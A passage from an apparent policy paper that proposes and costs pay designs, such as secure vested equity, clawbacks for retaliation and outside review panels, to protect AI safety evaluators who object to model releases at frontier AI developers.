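The main objection is that the company loses a quick remedy against someone who steals its secrets. It could still sue, as it would if the thief owned no shares, and the agreement could let it recover vested equity once a court had found theft or fraud. OpenAI says it never used its power to cancel vested equity, so giving up that power should have made little difference to the company.

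### 2. Equal sale rights for former staff

Former employees would sell in the same tender offers as current ones, at the same price and up to the same limit. If holders offered more shares than the buyers wanted, everyone would sell the same fraction. This would also reduce the discretion effect, because leaving after a dispute would no longer affect a person's chance to sell. The base case leaves out the risk of exclusion. Including a 30% chance of four years without a sale would add about $310,000 to L.

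OpenAI has had most of these terms since June 2024, but it gives current staff priority when an offer is oversubscribed. In the earlier example of a $1.6 billion sale, this meant former staff could sell only 40% of what they offered. With equal rights, both groups would sell 84%.

Five senators asked OpenAI to drop any terms it could use to penalise public critics, including the power to exclude them from tender offers (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). In its reply, OpenAI repeated its promise not to cancel vested equity but did not address tender offers, although it had already changed its rules on them in June.

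Recruits should value a grant more if they know they can sell it after leaving. This gives a company a reason to let former employees join these sales on the same terms as current staff, though it might object that the sales are meant to retain staff and that buying shares from people who have left doesn't do that. Including former employees also costs the company no cash when outside investors buy the shares.

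### 3. Pay set by an independent board committee

A committee of independent directors would decide the salary, bonus and equity of senior safety and audit staff. It would also set their objectives, which would not include release dates, revenue or the share price. For example, a head of evaluations might have to finish the required tests before each release review, record how the team reached its conclusions, and follow up any danger that earlier tests had missed. Executives could comment in writing but could not propose amounts. The design limits executives' discretion over bonuses and top-up grants. Staff would also be at less risk of dismissal if the committee had to approve it.

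The design combines bank rules for control staff with Schuett's proposal for an internal audit function that reports to the board. Schuett's auditors would look for dangerous capabilities that the company had not tested for, sit in on discussions of test results and challenge optimistic interpretations. They would also interview staff and read documents to check whether the company was following its safety framework.

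Schuett also wants internal audit to take reports from whistleblowers. The auditors could bring a complaint to the board without letting sensitive information leave the company. But Schuett doesn't propose terms for the auditors' pay. Unless the board committee also sets that pay, the chief executive could still decide how much equity the people investigating the complaint receive.

Schuett concedes that internal audit could delay a release by weeks or months, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Those who do can ask for high pay, which makes it harder to pay them differently from their colleagues.

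The EU has since adopted part of this idea in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. One way to meet its rule on responsibilities is to have a head of internal audit, or someone similar, report to the board on whether risk management is adequate. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives that encourage "an unbiased assessment" of risk, but the Code does not specify the incentives.

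Part-time directors may struggle to tell good evaluation work from bad, but they can ask internal audit and outside evaluators for an opinion. They can also see every employee's rating, which an employee who suspects retaliation usually cannot. Suppose 15% of evaluators normally get a low rating, and four of the ten who objected to a release last year got one. At least four would get one by chance about one time in 20, so the committee would have good reason to question the managers.

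### 4. Top-up grants by formula

Each year, every member of the safety staff would receive the median top-up grant for engineers at the same grade. Only the board committee could reduce the grant, and only for misconduct, so a manager's low rating would not affect it. Pay set by grade is ordinary in public service. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes its salary figures for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, from published civil service pay bands and advertised ranges.

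Suppose objecting raises an evaluator's chance of a low rating from 15% to 40%, and a low rating means losing a $1 million grant. Objecting then costs the evaluator $250,000 on average. The formula removes this cost, which is part of the discretion effect.

Guaranteeing grants also means paying people who do poor work. In a team of 100 where 15 would normally have missed their grants, the company would spend an extra $15 million a year. It could save some of that by dismissing the worst performers, and a manager has to justify a dismissal more fully than a low rating. Managers could also retaliate by withholding promotions, so people outside the evaluator's chain of command should decide on them.

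### 5. More salary, or a diversified fund

The company would replace some or all of an evaluator's equity with salary or with a stake in a fund that holds shares in many companies. People in the AI safety field have proposed paying risk evaluators in cash since at least 2024, and the fund is a new variation on that idea. Both options remove the ownership effect, but only salary also reduces lock-in.

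If the base-case evaluator exchanges all $5 million for a fund and the unvested part keeps its vesting schedule, L falls only from $783,000 to $740,000. Bad news about the company no longer reduces the evaluator's wealth, but dismissal would still cost the evaluator $3 million in unvested pay.

Salary makes a much larger difference. The evaluator's $3 million of unvested equity is about two years of stock pay at OpenAI's 2025 average. If the company had instead paid $1.5 million a year in cash on top of a $500,000 salary, the evaluator would have no company equity to lose, but would lose more salary while looking for another job. The base case puts the cost of job loss at $200,000, or about five months of the $500,000 salary. At $2 million a year, the same period without pay would cost $800,000, and L would be $160,000.

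US federal officials who have to sell shares because of a conflict of interest can defer the tax if they reinvest the money in government bonds or a diversified fund. Company employees get no such relief, so exchanging their equity works best before it vests, when they normally owe no tax on it.

The main objection to paying safety staff in cash instead of equity is that they would miss the growth in the share price. An employee who wants a 20% yearly return to make up for the risk of holding one company's stock should value $1 of shares that they must keep for four years at 48 cents if they expect the price to stay the same. The shares are worth 96 cents to them if they expect the price to double, and $2.41 if they expect it to rise fivefold. The more growth staff expect, the more cash a company would need to pay to replace their equity.

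Share prices can also fall. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic's first traded at $111.50 and closed on Friday 20 November at $88.30, a drop of about a fifth.

Paying 100 safety staff $1.5 million each in cash instead of stock would cost $150 million a year. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A year of the cash pay would take about 0.13% of that. Most of the $117 billion has other uses, but the share needed is small enough that cost alone is a weak reason to refuse.

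### 6. Pay after a documented safety dispute

A company could let employees who put a safety concern in writing keep part of their unvested equity if, within the next year, it dismisses them or they resign over the concern. The equity could keep vesting for a fixed period, or the company could pay its value immediately as severance. This reduces lock-in. If vested equity is also safe and the base-case evaluator keeps $1 million of the $3 million unvested, L falls to $486,000.

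The employee would file the concern with internal audit, which would record the date. The company would have 30 days to respond, much as it does when an executive claims "good reason" to resign. If the employee later left, someone outside management would check that the concern was about safety, rested on reasonable evidence and came before any warning about poor work. Nobody would have to decide whether the employee was right, and the company could not ask for silence in return.

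The concern would not have to involve a broken law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) quote the "Right to Warn" letter as calling ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient".

Nobody who wanted to keep the job would gain by leaving under this design, though critics could call it paying people to quit. In the base case, resigning in protest now costs the evaluator $3.3 million, and it would still cost $2.2 million with this design and secure vested equity.

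Staff who were about to leave anyway, or who expected to be fired for poor work, would have a reason to invent a concern. If 15 of 100 safety staff left in a year and each received $1 million, the company would pay $15 million, a tenth of the team's yearly stock pay at OpenAI's average. The actual cost should be much lower, since some claims would fail the checks. A company could reduce it further by lowering the cap.

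Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows why the wording of a deferred-pay term matters. He feared future lapses but told Mills that he had not seen any. He would probably have received nothing under a term that required evidence of a specific problem, but a term broad enough to cover him would cover almost anyone who feared advanced AI. Payment might also have made his warning less convincing.

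### 7. Clawback from leaders who retaliate

Executives' contracts would let the company cancel unvested equity, and recover some of what had already vested, if a court, a regulator or an outside panel found that the executive had punished someone for raising a safety concern. British banks can already recover pay for misbehaviour, but this trigger is narrower. The design would mainly make the evaluator less likely to be dismissed. If it cut the probability of dismissal from 20% to 10%, L would fall from $783,000 to $466,000 without any change to the evaluator's pay.

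The penalty would have to be large because retaliation is hard to prove. Suppose an executive stands to gain $2 million from getting rid of an evaluator before a release, and the chance of a finding against the executive is 10%. The company would have to take back more than $20 million for retaliation to lose the executive money on average. It could take that much from a founder, but many managers below the top don't have that much to lose.

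A heavy penalty also gives the executive a reason to settle quietly, which could hide the retaliation from the board. To prevent this, the company could require the board committee to approve every settlement with safety staff.

Managers might also become afraid to criticise anyone who had ever raised a concern. A clear definition of retaliation would reduce that fear. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* gives a useful starting list, which includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile working environment. That part of the Code covers people who publish information about the risks or give it to the authorities, so a company would have to extend the list to internal objections. It should also let managers defend a negative evaluation with records they made before the objection.

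### 8. Deferred pay that only an outside panel can reduce

Executives could still dismiss an evaluator, but the evaluator's unvested pay would stay with a trustee and continue to vest. Only a panel from outside the company could reduce it, and only for serious misconduct such as falsifying or hiding a result. An evaluator who left for a better job would lose the unvested pay as usual. The design limits both lock-in and discretion over deferred pay, and keeps some of that pay available to punish dishonesty.

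Choosing the panel would be difficult. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* compares possible outside reviewers for a related job. According to the paper, law firms know how to gather evidence and interview staff but probably lack expertise in frontier AI, while AI evaluation firms have that expertise but have never carried out compliance reviews. It suggests combining different kinds of firm. An employment lawyer could chair the panel, with a technical evaluator as another member.

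A panel that the company chooses and pays may favour the company. One solution, borrowed from arbitration, is for each side to pick one member and for those two to pick the third. The members would serve fixed terms for fixed fees, hold no equity in the company and do no other work for it, much like Anthropic's trustees.

The company would also keep paying some people it had dismissed for good reason. If it dismissed three of its 100 evaluators in a year for poor work, and each had $3 million unvested, it would pay them $9 million in total.

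### The designs by formula

The next table applies the designs to the base case. The last column uses the earlier invented assumptions that an objection has a one-in-four chance of success and that evaluators value success at amounts spread evenly between zero and $10 million.

| Designs in force | Expected cost L | Share who would object |
|---|---|---|
| None | $783,000 | 69% |
| All equity exchanged for a fund | $740,000 | 70% |
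| Secure vested equity | $684,000 | 73% |
| Secure vested equity, and $1m of unvested pay kept after a dispute | $486,000 | 81% |
| Half the equity paid as salary | $472,000 | 81% |
| The two protections in the fourth row, plus clawback that halves the risk of dismissal | $268,000 | 89% |
| All equity paid as salary | $160,000 | 94% |
| Secure vested equity, and a panel that wrongly cancels unvested pay in one dismissal out of ten | $149,000 | 94% |

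The fund has the smallest effect because most of the cost in the base case is lock-in. It would have a larger effect for an early employee with a large vested holding.

The table omits equal sale rights, committee control and formula-based top-ups because the base case does not include exclusion from sales or missed grants. If an evaluator faces both a 30% chance of exclusion and a $250,000 expected loss from a low rating, L starts at about $1.3 million, and these designs could remove up to $560,000 of it.

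Companies can also encourage objections by taking them more seriously. If half of all objections succeeded instead of a quarter, objecting would be worthwhile for an evaluator who valued success at $1.6 million or more, down from $3.1 million, with no change to anyone's pay. The internal auditors Schuett proposes could help, since a board is more likely to act if it hears about a flawed test from two independent sources.

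### Rivals' offers and the status of safety staff

A developer that stops paying evaluators in equity has to compete for them with developers that still offer it. *Regulating AI Agents* describes competitive pay as a major barrier to hiring technical staff for the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The next table gives the paper's figures for base pay in senior technical roles.

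| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| European offices of leading AI companies | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The companies' figures leave out equity. Some people accept lower public-sector pay because they want the work. Geoffrey Irving, for example, left Google DeepMind for the UK institute. But a company that relied on such people would have fewer candidates.

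Competition can also improve terms, as it probably did when OpenAI shortened and then ended its vesting cliff. A grant is more valuable to everyone when vested equity is secure and sale rights are equal, so a company could advertise these terms. Replacing equity with cash is less attractive to recruits who expect the share price to soar.

Colleagues may also treat safety staff without equity as outsiders. They may take a warning more seriously from someone who stands to lose a lot of money, and engineers may accept a delay more readily from someone who shares its cost. A sound review process should not depend on how much money a finding cost the evaluator, but not every company has such a process.

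In the formula's base case, 69% of evaluators object and a quarter of their objections succeed, so about 17% of the problems they see lead to a successful objection. If the company paid all the equity as salary, more evaluators would object, so successful objections would become less common only if the loss of status cut the chance of success from 25% to below 19%. That could happen at a company where holding equity is seen as a sign of belonging, which is a reason to convert only part of the equity to salary at first.

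### Who counts as safety staff

At many developers, the same people build and test models. If only safety staff get special pay terms, engineers will ask for safety titles, and executives could deny a critic those terms by moving them to another team just before the next round of grants.

Developers could give all employees secure vested equity and equal rights to sell it. Pay after a safety dispute and clawback from leaders should depend on what an employee did, so that an engineer who reports a dangerous model gets the same protection as an evaluator.

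Only committee-set pay, formula-based top-ups, cash pay and the outside panel require a list of safety staff. The board committee could keep the list and include anyone who spends more than half their time testing models, reviewing releases or auditing safeguards. People who left the team would stay on the list for a year. Someone who spends 40% of their time on evaluations would not be on the list but would still have the protections that cover everyone.

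### A board that wants the release too

Directors often own shares and may want a release as much as the chief executive does. They could approve a smaller bonus for a difficult head of evaluations, or choose a panel they expect to be lenient with management. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, but they elect directors who can own shares. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could set safety staff's pay, though the nonprofit owns a large stake in the business.

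Terms that leave the board no discretion are safer. If an evaluator's contract includes secure vested equity, a top-up formula and payment after a dispute, directors cannot withdraw these terms without breaching the contract. Clawback from leaders and committee-set pay depend much more on directors' willingness to act.

A board that shares leadership's interests may not offer these terms. Schuett argues that society should not rely on companies to set up internal audit voluntarily and that regulation will eventually be necessary. Signatories to the EU's Code already have to keep track of their processes and key decisions in following its safety chapter, and the AI Office can ask for this information. It could use this power to ask how a company rewards its evaluators. The European Commission notes, however, that the chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

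The Code lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. To test whether such reforms work, a company could run this survey before and after changing its pay terms and publish the results for safety staff separately.

### Listed companies, private companies and divisions

The best designs depend on how staff receive their shares and who controls the company's pay.

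| Design | Listed company, such as Anthropic | Private company, such as OpenAI | Division, such as Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure vested equity | Mostly in place once shares reach staff | Urgent | Mostly in place |
| Equal sale rights | Useful until the lock-up ends | Urgent | Unnecessary |
| Committee-set pay | Suitable | Suitable | Needs the parent's board |
| Formula-based top-ups | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |
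| Salary or a fund | Easy to arrange | Costs scarce cash | Easy to arrange |
| Pay after a dispute | Suitable | Needs sale rights or cash severance | Suitable |
| Clawback from leaders | Suitable | Suitable | Must cover the parent's executives |
| Outside panel | Suitable | Suitable, if staff can sell what vests | Needs the parent's consent |

A private company should first protect vested equity and the right to sell it, because the other protections depend on them. Continued vesting is worth little to a dismissed evaluator if the company can exclude them from every tender offer. Cash severance avoids this problem, but the company has to fund it.

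At a listed company, the larger risks are dismissal and smaller top-up grants, so payment after a dispute and formula-based grants would help more. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee executives' pay but exempts controlled companies. As a controlled company, Anthropic may have to adopt this oversight voluntarily.

Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent, Alphabet, which they can sell on the stock market. A problem with one AI model also affects the share price less when a company has many other businesses. A delayed release that reduced a company's value by $15 billion would lower the share price by 1% at a company worth $1.5 trillion, but by only a third as much at one worth $4.5 trillion. Many of the division's staff work in London, where British law protects workers who report a danger to health or safety and sets no cap on compensation if they lose their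 jobs for it.

When an AI developer is a division of a larger company, it is hard to find someone independent to set safety staff's pay. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council, but Shane Legg, one of the division's founders, leads it. Alphabet's directors are less involved in disputes at the division, but they also know less about them. They could ask Alphabet's internal auditors to report on how the division treats evaluators who object, provided Google DeepMind's executives have no influence over those auditors' pay.
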